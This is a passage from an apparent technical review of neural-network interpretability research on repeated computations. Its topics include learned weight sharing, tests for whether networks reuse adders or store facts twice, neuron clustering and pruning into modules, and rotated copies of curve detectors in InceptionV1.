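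These experiments suggest that gradient descent preserves a convolution much more readily than it finds one. If a network began as a convolution and was later trained without the constraints, its filters at different positions should still be nearly equal, which makes the convolution easier to recover. Recovery may be harder if the network was fully connected from the start.

### Learning the sharing rule itself

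In the equation vec(W) = Uv, Zhou and colleagues made the sharing matrix U something that a network can learn, along with the filter values v. Take a layer with four inputs and two outputs that applies the filter v = (1, 2, 3):

| Entry of W | Row of U | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1, input 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Output 1, input 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Output 1, input 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Output 1, input 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
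| Output 2, input 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Output 2, input 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Output 2, input 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Output 2, input 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

The upper half of U places the filter at the first position, and the lower half places it one step to the right. If v changes to (−1, 2, −1), the same U produces the rows (−1, 2, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 2, −1), which apply an edge detector at the same two positions.

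A single weight matrix can't determine U, because the value 2 in the table could be a copy of the first filter's second value or twice its first value. The second filter rules out doubling, because twice its first value is −2. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on many related tasks, each with its own filter but all with the same sharing rule.

Training has an inner and an outer loop. For each task, the inner loop holds U fixed and adjusts v to fit a few examples. The outer loop then tests the result on other examples from the same task and adjusts U to reduce the error. After training, U stays fixed, and a new task requires only a new v. This is a form of meta-learning, which means using many tasks to learn how to learn new ones.

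In the main test, each of 400 training tasks applied a different random three-weight filter to lists of random numbers. Each new task came with only one example. With 20 examples per training task, the method's mean squared error on the new tasks was 0.00 to two decimal places, the same as for a network with convolution built in. A fully connected network trained by ordinary meta-learning had an error of 3.4. The learned U consisted of blocks that each moved the filter one step further, as in the table, so the method recovered both the repeated function and the places where it applies.

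The learned rule also worked with partial sharing. In one variant, the filter at each position was a different mixture of two basic filters. The learned rule had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.53 for the built-in convolution, which had to use the same filter everywhere.

A full sharing matrix is large because it has a row for every weight and a column for every filter value. For the layer with 576 neurons, 784 inputs and a 25-value filter, it would have 11.3 million entries. Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of values to learn by building U from smaller matrices. In their image experiments with rotations and reflections, they also build in the convolution and learn only the other symmetries.

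### Later methods

van der Linden, García-Castellanos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning symmetries via weight-sharing with doubly stochastic tensors*, removed the need for many tasks. Their method learns the filter and the sharing rule together while training on a single task. Each block of the sharing matrix must be a soft permutation, a square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. To get one, the method starts with positive numbers and alternately rescales the rows and the columns. If every entry ends up at 0 or 1, the block simply rearranges the filter's values, and otherwise it blends several rearrangements.

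Training on rotated handwritten digits produced first-layer blocks that closely resembled quarter turns. Accuracy was 98.0%, compared with 99.0% for a network with quarter turns built in. On digits that varied in size, the network with the learned rule reached 99.3%, compared with 97.5% for the one with built-in quarter turns. On CIFAR-10, the new method matched an ordinary convolutional network that had about three times as many parameters.

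But van der Linden and colleagues built in the shifts to limit computation, so the method didn't have to discover convolution. They also report that the learned blocks in later layers can be nearly identical, and that the patterns don't always have a clear interpretation. A learned sharing rule can therefore improve a network without making it clear to an analyst what the network repeats.

Other recent methods look for symmetries outside the weights. *SymmetryLens* (2024) searches raw data for transformations that preserve both its distribution and a notion of locality, which could supply a sharing rule for a new network. *LieAugmenter* (2025) trains a network with no built-in symmetry while learning which transformations to apply to the training examples, and penalises the network for responding inconsistently to them. It doesn't assume that a transformation found in the data is also a symmetry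 of the task. A particular network also may not use every symmetry of the images, which matters when explaining how it works.

### What an analyst can do without retraining

β-LASSO and repeated pruning both produce a new network, whose local filters may not exist in the original. An analyst could instead delete the small weights of a finished network once and check whether its outputs change. This should reveal the windows in the converted networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues, where the other weights are orders of magnitude smaller, although deleting those weights sometimes costs accuracy. It is unlikely to work on Neyshabur's ordinarily trained network, whose filters are dense.

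Some tests only run the network and leave its weights unchanged. *SEIS* (2026) scores each layer by comparing its activations for an image and for a geometrically transformed copy. In ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the equivariance score was about 0.95 in early layers and declined with depth, while the score for invariance (activations staying the same) rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Schlesinger and colleagues tracked their own equivariance score for each layer while training fully connected networks. Such scores can suggest which layers to examine, but they don't identify a filter or list its positions.

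One could in principle fit the factorisation vec(W) = Uv to fixed weights. Zhou and colleagues needed many tasks to determine U, and a finished network has only one set of weights. But a convolutional layer usually has many filters that follow the same sharing rule, so the filters could replace the tasks. The analyst would first have to work out which neurons belong to which filter. None of these papers attempts this.

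One could likewise fit soft permutations to the rows of a trained weight matrix to check whether one row is a rearrangement of another, but with 784 inputs this test is too easy to pass. If two rows are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, sorting both makes them almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99, so some rearrangement of one row will always closely match the other. A match is convincing only if the same rearrangement of the columns turns every neuron's weights into those of another neuron in the layer.

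## Two additions in one network, and other tests for modules and reuse

A filter belongs to a single neuron, so an analyst can look for copies of it by comparing rows of a weight matrix. A network may also repeat a larger computation that takes many neurons in several layers, such as adding two numbers. Csordás and colleagues designed a task to test whether a network that has to add twice uses one adder or two.

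The network receives four numbers a, b, c and d between 0 and 99, and must output a + b and c + d modulo 100, that is, the last two digits of each sum. Each input digit turns on one of ten neurons, and each output digit also has ten neurons, so there are 80 inputs and 40 outputs. The two sums have separate inputs and outputs, but they are the same function applied to numbers from the same distribution. A single adder would be enough if the network could send both pairs through it.

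### Learning which weights a sum needs

Csordás and colleagues train the network on both sums and then freeze its weights. They learn a mask that marks each weight as 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), using only examples of a + b. They learn a second mask the same way, using only examples of c + d.

Gradient descent can't adjust ones and zeros directly, so the method learns a probability for each weight. Weight wᵢ gets an adjustable number lᵢ, and at each training step the method keeps the weight with probability

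σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

and otherwise sets it to zero. All the probabilities start at 0.9. Training raises lᵢ when the weight helps with the sum, and a penalty pushes every lᵢ down, so weights that don't help drop out. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. It cannot rescale a weight, which limits its freedom to build a new function out of the old ones.

If the penalty is too weak, both masks keep many weights that neither sum needs, so the sums seem to share them, but a penalty that is too strong removes weights that the sums do need. To choose its strength, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full task, raise the penalty until accuracy begins to fall, and then lower it slightly.

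They measure sharing by dividing the number of weights that appear in both masks by the number that appear in at least one. If each mask keeps 100 weights and 20 of them are the same, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%. But nobody knows how much overlap to expect, and the figure changes with the size of the network. They therefore prefer to invert a mask, removing exactly the weights it keeps, and then test both sums.

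### Removing one adder

The masks overlapped little in the hidden layers and not at all in the first and last layers. The table shows the accuracy after removing the weights for one sum. Every network got both sums right before the removal, and guessing would give 1% accuracy.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
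| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for c + d | 99% | 3% |

Each sum mostly survives without the weights that the other one uses. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to add twice.

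As noted earlier, a feedforward network that receives all four numbers at once can't reuse an adder, so giving it all four wouldn't test whether it learns to reuse one. Csordás and colleagues therefore give the feedforward network one pair per pass, with zeros in place of the other pair. The LSTM is recurrent and could have added one pair after the other even when it received both together, so reuse was possible in every row of the table.

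They also showed that the masks can detect reuse. They took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the two pairs. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. The edit also shows that a network with one adder exists, although training doesn't find it.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To share an adder, the network has to translate both pairs into the same internal code. Each pair has its own randomly initialized input weights, so the hidden layers initially receive 27 in one code from a and in another from c. Nothing in the task rewards the network for making the codes agree.

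Another of their experiments removed part of this difficulty. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits under 11 different shuffles of the pixels, one after another. Only the first layer has to change to undo a shuffle, so the method gave every new task a fresh first layer and learned masks that selected old or unused weights in the other layers. The tasks still shared less than 20% of their weights until the unused ones ran out. Initialising the masks to strongly favour old weights increased sharing considerably. Networks can apparently reuse more weights in this setting than they do by default.

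### Addition and multiplication through the same inputs

In a companion task, the network either adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100, and two extra inputs specify which. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs. Their masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between them.

With only the weights in the addition mask, the feedforward network added even when the input specified multiplication. This suggests that each operation has its own weights, and Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to specialise but not to reuse. However, the evidence for specialisation is weaker than the evidence against reuse. Removing the addition weights left accuracy at 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication, but removing the multiplication weights, which were 3.8 times as numerous, left it at 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. In the LSTM, removing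 either set reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is limited.

Overlap in weights can mislead someone looking for repeated functions. In one task, two different functions shared weights because they had the same inputs and outputs, while in another, two instances of the same function shared very few because their inputs and outputs were separate.

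### A convolution would fail the same test

Suppose an analyst applies the masks to the 8 by 8 unrolled convolution. One task needs only the output at position 3, and another only the output at position 6. The first mask keeps the three weights in row 3, and the second keeps the three in row 6. The overlap is zero, so by this test the layer has no reuse, although both rows contain the same filter. If the program stores the filter once and the masks act on the stored values, both masks keep the same three weights and the overlap is 100%.

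So a low overlap between masks rules out reuse but not copies. The edited double-addition network is another example, because its first layer contained two identical sets of input weights that the masks counted as unshared.

The overlap also may not rule out reuse in the feedforward network, because a mask finds one set of weights that is sufficient for a sum, and there may be others. When Csordás and colleagues removed the a + b weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers complete, the network still got around 90% of both sums right. They take this as a sign that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition.

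The spare adder for a + b could be the one that c + d uses. The 1% accuracy on a + b with the c + d mask doesn't rule this out, because that mask also removes the input weights of a and b, which c + d doesn't need. A better test would apply the c + d mask only to the hidden layers, keep all the input and output weights, and measure accuracy on a + b. High accuracy would mean that the hidden layers can reuse an adder. Training two masks for the same sum and measuring their overlap would also help. Csordás and colleagues did this for an image classifier, where repeated masks agreed on 93% of their weights, but the large feedforward adder may be less consistent. It was the one network in which applying a mask to only half of the layers clearly reduced accuracy, and a smaller version didn't have this problem.

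### Are the two adders the same inside?

Both adders compute the same function from numbers to sums, since the task requires it, but the masks don't show whether they compute it in the same way. For example, one adder might add the digits and carry, while the other has memorised parts of the addition table.

To test whether the two adders are copies, an analyst could feed the same 10,000 possible pairs of numbers to each and record the hidden activations. The analyst could then match each neuron in one adder to the neuron in the other with the most similar activations, allowing for differences in scale. If the adders are strict copies, the weights between matched neurons will also agree.

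Adders that fail this test may still use the same method, because one of them might spread a step over several neurons. The analyst could then compare the steps. The units digits produce a carry in 27 + 35 = 62 but not in 21 + 35 = 56. Suppose some activations in the first adder seem to represent the carry. Replacing them during 27 + 35 with their values from 21 + 35 should change the answer to 52. If the matching activations in the second adder have the same effect, both adders use a carry.

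A more demanding experiment would translate the first adder's activations halfway through the sum and let the second adder finish it. The analyst should fit the translation on some pairs and test it on others, because with 2,000 neurons per layer a flexible translation could fit by chance. Adders from two separately trained networks would provide a baseline. If the two adders in one network are no more alike than those, their similarity comes from the task and the training method rather than from anything particular to that network.

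### Grouping neurons by the strength of their connections

Weight masks can find only functions that the analyst thought of in advance. Another family of methods looks for modules in the connections alone. These methods treat each neuron as a point in a graph, and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. They then look for a division into groups X₁, X₂ and so on that makes the following quantity small:

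n-cut = Σ cut(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here cut(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections between group Xᵢ and the other groups. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so connections inside the group are counted twice. An algorithm called spectral clustering finds an approximate solution.

We can apply the formula to the 8-sample convolution with the filter (1, 2, 3), putting the first four inputs and first four output neurons in one group and the rest in the other. Only two connections cross the boundary, with strengths 3 and 1, so the cut is 4. The volume of each group is 44, so the n-cut is 4/44 + 4/44, or 0.18. If all 64 weights were equally strong, the n-cut would be 1.

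By this measure, the left and right halves of the signal are good modules, even though a convolution has no natural place to divide the signal. The measure also doesn't detect the repeated filter. Flipping the signs of half the weights at random would destroy the repetition but leave the n-cut at 0.18.

Trained networks usually divide into groups of neurons more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups matter to the accuracy of image classifiers. They clustered the neurons, removed one cluster at a time within a layer, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Removing a cluster was among the most damaging removals more often than chance would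 predict, but the average loss wasn't always greater than for random groups. Clustering can therefore suggest which neurons to examine together, but each cluster still needs testing.

The result also depends on how similarity between neurons is measured. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the hidden neurons of digit classifiers by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they affect the output. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed on the groups, but input-based and output-based measures agreed little with each other. In the addition and multiplication network, for example, two neurons could both detect that a number ends in 7, while one serves the adder and the other the multiplier. Lange and colleagues also cite evidence that parts with very sparse connections between them do not necessarily do separate jobs.

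Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured the fraction of a layer's sum of squared weights that lies inside its clusters. When they divided a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters, the fraction was 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. They call such clusters highly enmeshed. The convolution above scores 0.90 when cut in half, so a layer can score high even if its clusters don't perform different functions.

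They then trained networks with an extra reward for keeping weights inside clusters fixed in advance. A small transformer learned addition modulo a number perfectly with no connections between clusters. In image classifiers, the circuits for individual classes became smaller, which makes them easier to study. But the clusters didn't specialise more than those of ordinary networks. In the image classifiers, they specialised in certain classes with or without the reward, though one cluster in the rewarded network was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised in either case.

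This limits what one can gain by forcing a network to split into separate clusters. Clusters with no connections between them meet part of the definition of a module, because they don't depend on each other inside the layer. But a cluster doesn't necessarily do one job that a person could name.

### Pruning a network down to its modules

*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) instead uses tasks whose correct division into parts is known. Its networks learn Boolean functions, which turn one list of zeros and ones into another. Patil and colleagues build each function from AND and OR gates, so they know which gates form a separate part and which results the function uses more than once.

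Ordinary training didn't reproduce these divisions. In one task, outputs 1 and 2 depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4. Patil and colleagues multiplied the absolute weights along every path from an input to an output and added up the products. In networks with two or three hidden layers, they could not show that the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were weaker than the others. The network may still have kept the two halves separate, because the effects of positive and negative paths can cancel.

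Their remedy has three stages:

1. Remove the hidden neurons that matter least, retrain, and repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy. Then go back a step and remove fewer at a time.
2. Do the same with individual connections, starting with the smallest weights.
3. Within each layer, group the neurons that lead to the same later neurons. Then merge groups in adjacent layers if nearly all of their connections run between them.

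The order of the first two stages matters. Removing only connections revealed separate inputs but left too many neurons in layers where the function needed just three. Removing neurons first forces the network to compute a result once and send it everywhere it is used.

Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials for each function, with different widths, depths and random starts. The method usually found the right modules when the network was deeper than the function required. They also varied the number of outputs that used the same intermediate result from one to eight, and the method succeeded more often when more outputs used it.

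Counting connections suggests why. Suppose three gates feed two further gates, and each of those two supplies k outputs. The two gates need 6 incoming connections and 2k outgoing ones. Without them, the network connects every output directly to the first three gates, which takes 6k connections. The direct version needs 6 connections instead of 8 when k = 1, but 48 instead of 22 when k = 8. Pruning favours the version with fewer connections, so an intermediate result that the network uses only once may disappear.

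The recovered structure also varied with the network's depth. When the network had fewer layers than the function had levels, the method merged several modules into one. Many of the method's failures were valid descriptions of the same Boolean function, but used a few more connections than the original. They are small examples of the problem Méloux and colleagues raised, that several explanations can fit the same behaviour.

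Patil and colleagues call a result "reused" when it goes to several places. In a footnote, they distinguish this from applying one operation to new inputs, where they say a network has to relearn the operation each time. Their method therefore finds separate parts but does not look for repeated functions.

One of their experiments nevertheless contains a repeated function. In an image version of the double-addition task, the network receives two handwritten digits side by side and has to recognise both. In 33 of the 36 trials, pruning left two completely separate modules, one for each digit. The two modules could be copies, but Patil and colleagues didn't compare them.

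The comparison would be easier here than for the adders, because the modules are small and the analyst knows which pixel in the left image corresponds to which in the right. But pruning acts on each module separately and could remove different weights from two modules that were once very similar, so a poor match after pruning would not prove that the original network lacked copies. To find out, the analyst would have to examine the unpruned network.

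### Facts stored twice

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, offer a different test because their design includes one kind of reuse but not another. A transformer divides text into short units called tokens. Each layer applies the same weights at every token's position, but different layers normally have different weights. Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer can therefore use one multiplier twice in a × b + c × d, because both products can be computed in the same layer. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it takes place in a later layer with different weights.

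Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found the same pattern in the recall of facts. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The model also had to chain facts together. For example, if Maria's teacher is Jonas, and Jonas was born in Oslo, then Maria's teacher was born in Oslo. For 95% of the facts, the training data included some of the chains that could be made from them. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

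The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but it still got fewer than one in ten new chains right at that point. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new chains made from the first group of facts. This delayed improvement is called grokking. On chains made from the other 5% of facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps, although the network had learned each fact.

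To see why, Wang and colleagues ran the network on one question, replaced a single activation with its value from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the intermediate entity (Jonas in the example), and the upper layers then look up the second fact. A fact that can appear in either step therefore has to be stored twice, in the lower layers and in the upper ones. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if some training example uses it as a second step, and no example does this for the 5% of facts without chains.

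The evidence for two stores is indirect, since Wang and colleagues didn't isolate the weights that hold a fact in each place and compare them. But their account fits the failure closely. Even for the chains the network got wrong, the middle layers contained the correct intermediate entity, so only the second lookup failed.

Storing the facts twice takes more space than storing them once, but much less than memorising the chains. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, the training data contained about 274,000 chains. Memorising them along with the facts takes about 314,000 entries, while two stores of facts need at most 80,000. They believe this difference is why the network eventually moves from memorising to chaining. In support, they found that the change came sooner with more chains per fact and with a stronger penalty on large weights.

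On a comparison task, by contrast, the network succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The task was to decide, for example, which of two people was older, given facts about each one's age. The network can look up both ages at the same time, at different positions in the same layers, so one store is enough.

If the problem is that the lower and upper layers store facts separately, sharing weights between them should solve it. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, and the network learned to chain the remaining facts too, though much more slowly than the others.

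Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, separated two ways of sharing weights. A looped transformer runs the same three layers four times. A transformer with shared memory has an extra block of weights that it uses at several depths. Niu trained networks with looping, shared memory, both or neither, all with the equivalent of 12 layers, and used five random starts for each.

Niu also edited single facts. Suppose an edit changes Maria's teacher from Jonas to Elin, and the network names Elin when asked who Maria's teacher is. Does it also give Elin's birthplace when asked where Maria's teacher was born?

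| Network | Learns to chain facts seen only alone | Edits that reach the two-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0–3% |
| Looped | Yes | 4–30% |
| Ordinary with shared memory | Yes | 71–96% |
| Looped with shared memory | Yes | 78–92% |

Editing a stored fact is a kind of ablation test. If the network stores the fact in one place and reads it from there every time, the edit should change every answer that depends on the fact. If the network stores several copies, editing one leaves the others unchanged.

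The results for the ordinary network are consistent with separate stores, but Wang and colleagues explained only why a fact may be missing from the second step, and Niu edited the fact used in the first. The edit may have changed the direct answer late in the network, after the two-step computation had already retrieved the old fact.

The looped network applies the same weights four times, so it certainly reuses them, yet most edits didn't carry over. Niu's explanation is that the network doesn't store its facts in a separate place where one could find and overwrite them. A failed edit can therefore mean either that the network has several stores or that the analyst changed the wrong thing.

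Niu observed reuse more directly in the looped network with memory. The network's memory consists of many small subnetworks, and a router selects which ones to use. For each fact, Niu recorded which subnetwork had the most influence when the question was direct and when the same fact was the second step of a chain. The same subnetwork had the most influence in both cases for every fact tested, in all five networks. So the same weights retrieved the fact at two different points in the computation.

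These networks learned only a few thousand invented entities and the relations between them, and Niu doesn't claim that the findings extend to models trained on ordinary text. Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee that a network will apply its skill to everything it learns. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers with shared layers that had learned to chain facts, and found that this ability carried over to new facts less well than expected.

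## Rotated and mirrored copies of features in an image classifier

Researchers designed the tasks for the double-addition networks and the fact-storing transformers, so they knew in advance which function might repeat. In a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, they first have to find out what repeats. The best-studied example is InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes.

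InceptionV1 applies each filter at every position, so there is no need to search it for shifted copies. Its design doesn't tie a filter to rotated, mirrored or recoloured versions of itself, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that training had produced many such versions anyway. In this work, a "neuron" means a filter at all the positions where the network applies it. Each neuron uses the same weights at every position, but its rotated versions have their own weights. Olah and colleagues compare these versions to an inlined function in a computer program, whose code is copied in full wherever it is used.

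The clearest family consists of ten neurons in the fifth layer that detect curves, each at its own orientation. Line detectors form a similar family that repeats after 180°, because a line turned upside down looks the same, and detectors of hatched textures repeat after 90°. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Other neurons detect a spot of one colour surrounded by the opposite colour, and versions in different hues appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated versions become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for a dog's snout pointing left and right, become more common.

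Sometimes two transformations have the same effect. A colour-contrast neuron responds to one hue on one side of its receptive field and the opposite hue on the other. Turning the image by 180° swaps the two hues, and so does moving every hue halfway round the colour wheel. So a family with eight hues and eight angles has 32 distinct members rather than 64.

### Turning a curve and watching which neuron responds

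If the ten curve neurons are rotated versions of one detector, rotating an image should shift the response from one neuron to the next. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated photographs that strongly excited one of the neurons and recorded all ten responses. Each neuron responded most at its preferred orientation and less on either side, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose.

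Photographs contain much besides curves, so they repeated the test with drawings of curves whose orientation and radius they could set. Some of these drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average photograph did. Colour and brightness made little difference. But tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations, so the response doesn't vary perfectly smoothly with the shape of the curve.

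Treating the neurons as a family also saved the researchers work. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's responses, to check that strong responses went with curves. He did this for only one neuron, and the researchers expected the main findings to hold for the other nine. The rotation test makes that a reasonable inference, although the test could miss a rare second use of one neuron.

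As with the two adders, matching responses don't prove a matching computation, so an analyst also has to compare the weights.

### One rule for many weights

Let T be a transformation such as a quarter turn, and let T(a) be the neuron that detects the turned version of what neuron a detects. Olah and colleagues express the symmetry of the weights as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

For shifts, this rule is the weight sharing of an ordinary convolution. For rotations, the small grid of weights connecting a to b, with one weight for each relative position, has to rotate too. A square grid can rotate exactly only in steps of 90°, so at other angles the rule can hold only approximately.

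The rule is simplest when the inputs have no orientation. Fifteen neurons in the fourth layer respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, often where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that these neurons' strongest inputs come from two groups of third-layer neurons, and that all the detectors use the same two groups. To check this, they used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the connections with two mixtures of input neurons. All the detectors share these mixtures, but each detector has its own map of weights for each one. One mixture responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and neither depended much on the patterns' orientation.

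Suppose the weights from the fine-texture group to one detector are (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1), from the top row to the bottom, so the detector responds to fine texture on the left. Rotating this grid a quarter turn clockwise gives (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1), the weights of a detector that responds to fine texture at the top. The weights from the coarse-texture group are close to the same grid with the signs reversed. An analyst can therefore describe 30 grids, or 270 weights, with nine weights, fifteen angles and a change of sign.

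The real circuit has exceptions. One third-layer neuron already detects a contrast between textures in a particular direction, but it seems to contribute as another detector of fine texture, with weights that don't depend on that direction. Schubert and colleagues found the same two groups of inputs in three networks other than InceptionV1.

A circuit can also combine oriented neurons into one with no orientation. InceptionV1 builds a detector for a green spot on purple from green–purple contrast neurons. At the right edge of such a spot, green is on the left and purple on the right, so the contrast neuron for that arrangement should have positive weights on the right of the grid. The neuron for the opposite arrangement should have positive weights on the left. In the rule, T(b) is here the same neuron as b, and the weight grid rotates as the input neuron changes. Olah and colleagues note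 that the weights follow the same pattern as in the texture circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

*Zoom In*, an earlier essay from the same research group, describes a similar pattern in how the network detects dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored one detects heads facing right, and both run through three layers before a neuron combines them. The pathways contain matching neurons, but they are not independent, because each inhibits the other. The network learned the two cases separately, although it could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

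When both the inputs and the outputs have orientations, the weights depend on the angle between them. The fifth-layer curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the fourth layer. Take four orientations in each layer, and let A, B, C and D be the grids for an earlier curve that is 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° ahead of the later one:

| Earlier curve | To later curve at 0° | To 90° | To 180° | To 270° |
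|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | D turned 90° | C turned 180° | B turned 270° |
| 90° | B | A turned 90° | D turned 180° | C turned 270° |
| 180° | C | B turned 90° | A turned 180° | D turned 270° |
| 270° | D | C turned 90° | B turned 180° | A turned 270° |

The letters repeat along the diagonals, as the filter values do in an unrolled convolution on a ring. Grid A has positive weights along the line of the curve, so a short piece of matching curve at any point on that line increases the later neuron's response. Grid C has negative weights there, so a curve bending the opposite way suppresses the response. Each grid has 25 weights, and the rule reduces the 400 weights in the table to 100.

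In general, a rule with n orientations shortens the description of such a circuit by a factor of about n. With ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, the description would need 250 weights instead of 2,500. Stating the order of the ten neurons in a layer takes only 22 bits, far fewer than stating the order of an image's pixels. Olah and colleagues estimate that convolution already saves an analyst from studying tens of thousands of shifted copies of each feature. They hope that building in further symmetries could make early vision another order of magnitude simpler to understand.

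These savings assume that the copies agree. Olah and colleagues show the agreement in pictures but don't measure it, and they chose these four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. The grids are also approximations, because InceptionV1 combines its inputs into a few channels before applying the 5 by 5 filter, and the researchers multiply the two steps together, ignoring a ReLU between them.

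*Zoom In* reports stronger evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism. They set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the result closely imitated the original neurons. A direct test of the rule would be to replace the weights of all ten neurons with rotated versions of one grid and measure the change in the classifier's accuracy.

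### A network forced to have sixteen rotated copies

Olah and colleagues also trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, with rotation built in. They gave half of its features 16 rotated copies each and forced the other half to respond equally at every angle. The new network learned the same families of features as InceptionV1. There would be little reason to expect this if those families had come from a misreading of InceptionV1's neurons.

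The network with rotated copies learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors and of its detectors for object boundaries, sharp dents in outlines, and fur parting in a particular direction. Olah and colleagues matched the features by eye. The network's accuracy was "abysmal", which they attribute to not trying to tune it. The poor accuracy does little to weaken the claim that such a network naturally learns these features, but it means the experiment can't show whether an accurate classifier could do without the irregularities in InceptionV1's families.

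### Missing curves and longer snouts

The ten curve detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations partly fill these gaps. An analyst who assumed that the detectors covered every orientation would predict some that don't exist as single neurons.

Some families of features don't fit the mathematics of symmetry. Rotations form a group, which means that combining any two rotations, or undoing one, gives another rotation. Olah and colleagues also found detectors for the same dog head with a short or a long snout, and pairs that detect a human or a dog in the same arrangement. No simple operation on the pixels lengthens a snout, and repeated lengthening never returns it to its original size. The weights may still follow a common pattern, but a method that requires a group would exclude these families.

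Finding the families required inspecting many neurons, and Olah and colleagues warn that one member may be wired slightly differently from the rest. Some regularity may also not come from training. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) examines how a network's activations change with colour. Under the same protocol, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868, so the paper attributes much of the organisation to the input and the architecture. Random weights are unlikely to produce a family of ten curve detectors, but any claim that a whole layer responds regularly to a transformation needs an untrained network for comparison.

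### Searching for families automatically

A rotated or mirrored copy of a feature may seem to be missing because it doesn't have its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder is used to look for features that are spread over several neurons. It learns a long list of directions, each a mixture of neurons, such that any one set of activations is approximately the sum of a few of them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers and found curve features at several of the missing orientations.

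Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to two different curves. The neuron split mainly into two features that each respond to a single curve and one that responds to both. As Gorton raised the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew, so the double feature was probably an artifact of the method. The family of curve features is therefore more complete than it appears from the neurons alone.

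Gorton then automated the search for families in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). The method works as follows:

1. Show the network an image in 32 versions, at 16 angles and with or without a mirror flip. Record the fifth layer's activations at one point of the image, following that point as it moves.
2. Train an autoencoder that receives only the activations for the original version but has to predict all 32 sets.
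3. Divide each learned feature into 32 blocks, one for each version. Each block gives the feature's contribution to the activations for that version.
4. Compare every pair of features after rearranging the blocks of one of them in each of the 32 ways, and keep the highest similarity.

The angles are 22.5° apart, so a curve feature and a copy of it rotated by 90° should match after a shift of four blocks. In Gorton's plot of these similarities, the features form clusters that largely correspond to the families researchers had found by hand. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct clusters.

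The blocks also show a feature's rotational symmetry. With only four angles, a curve feature might have four different blocks (p, q, r, s), while a line feature would have (p, q, p, q). Using the full method, Gorton found that the blocks repeated every 360° for a curve feature and every 180° for a line feature.

The analyst still has to choose the transformations in advance, so this version would miss families that differ in hue or snout length. Gorton suggests adding hue and scale. The method also compares only activations, so it can find repeated functions but doesn't show whether the network builds them from matching weights.

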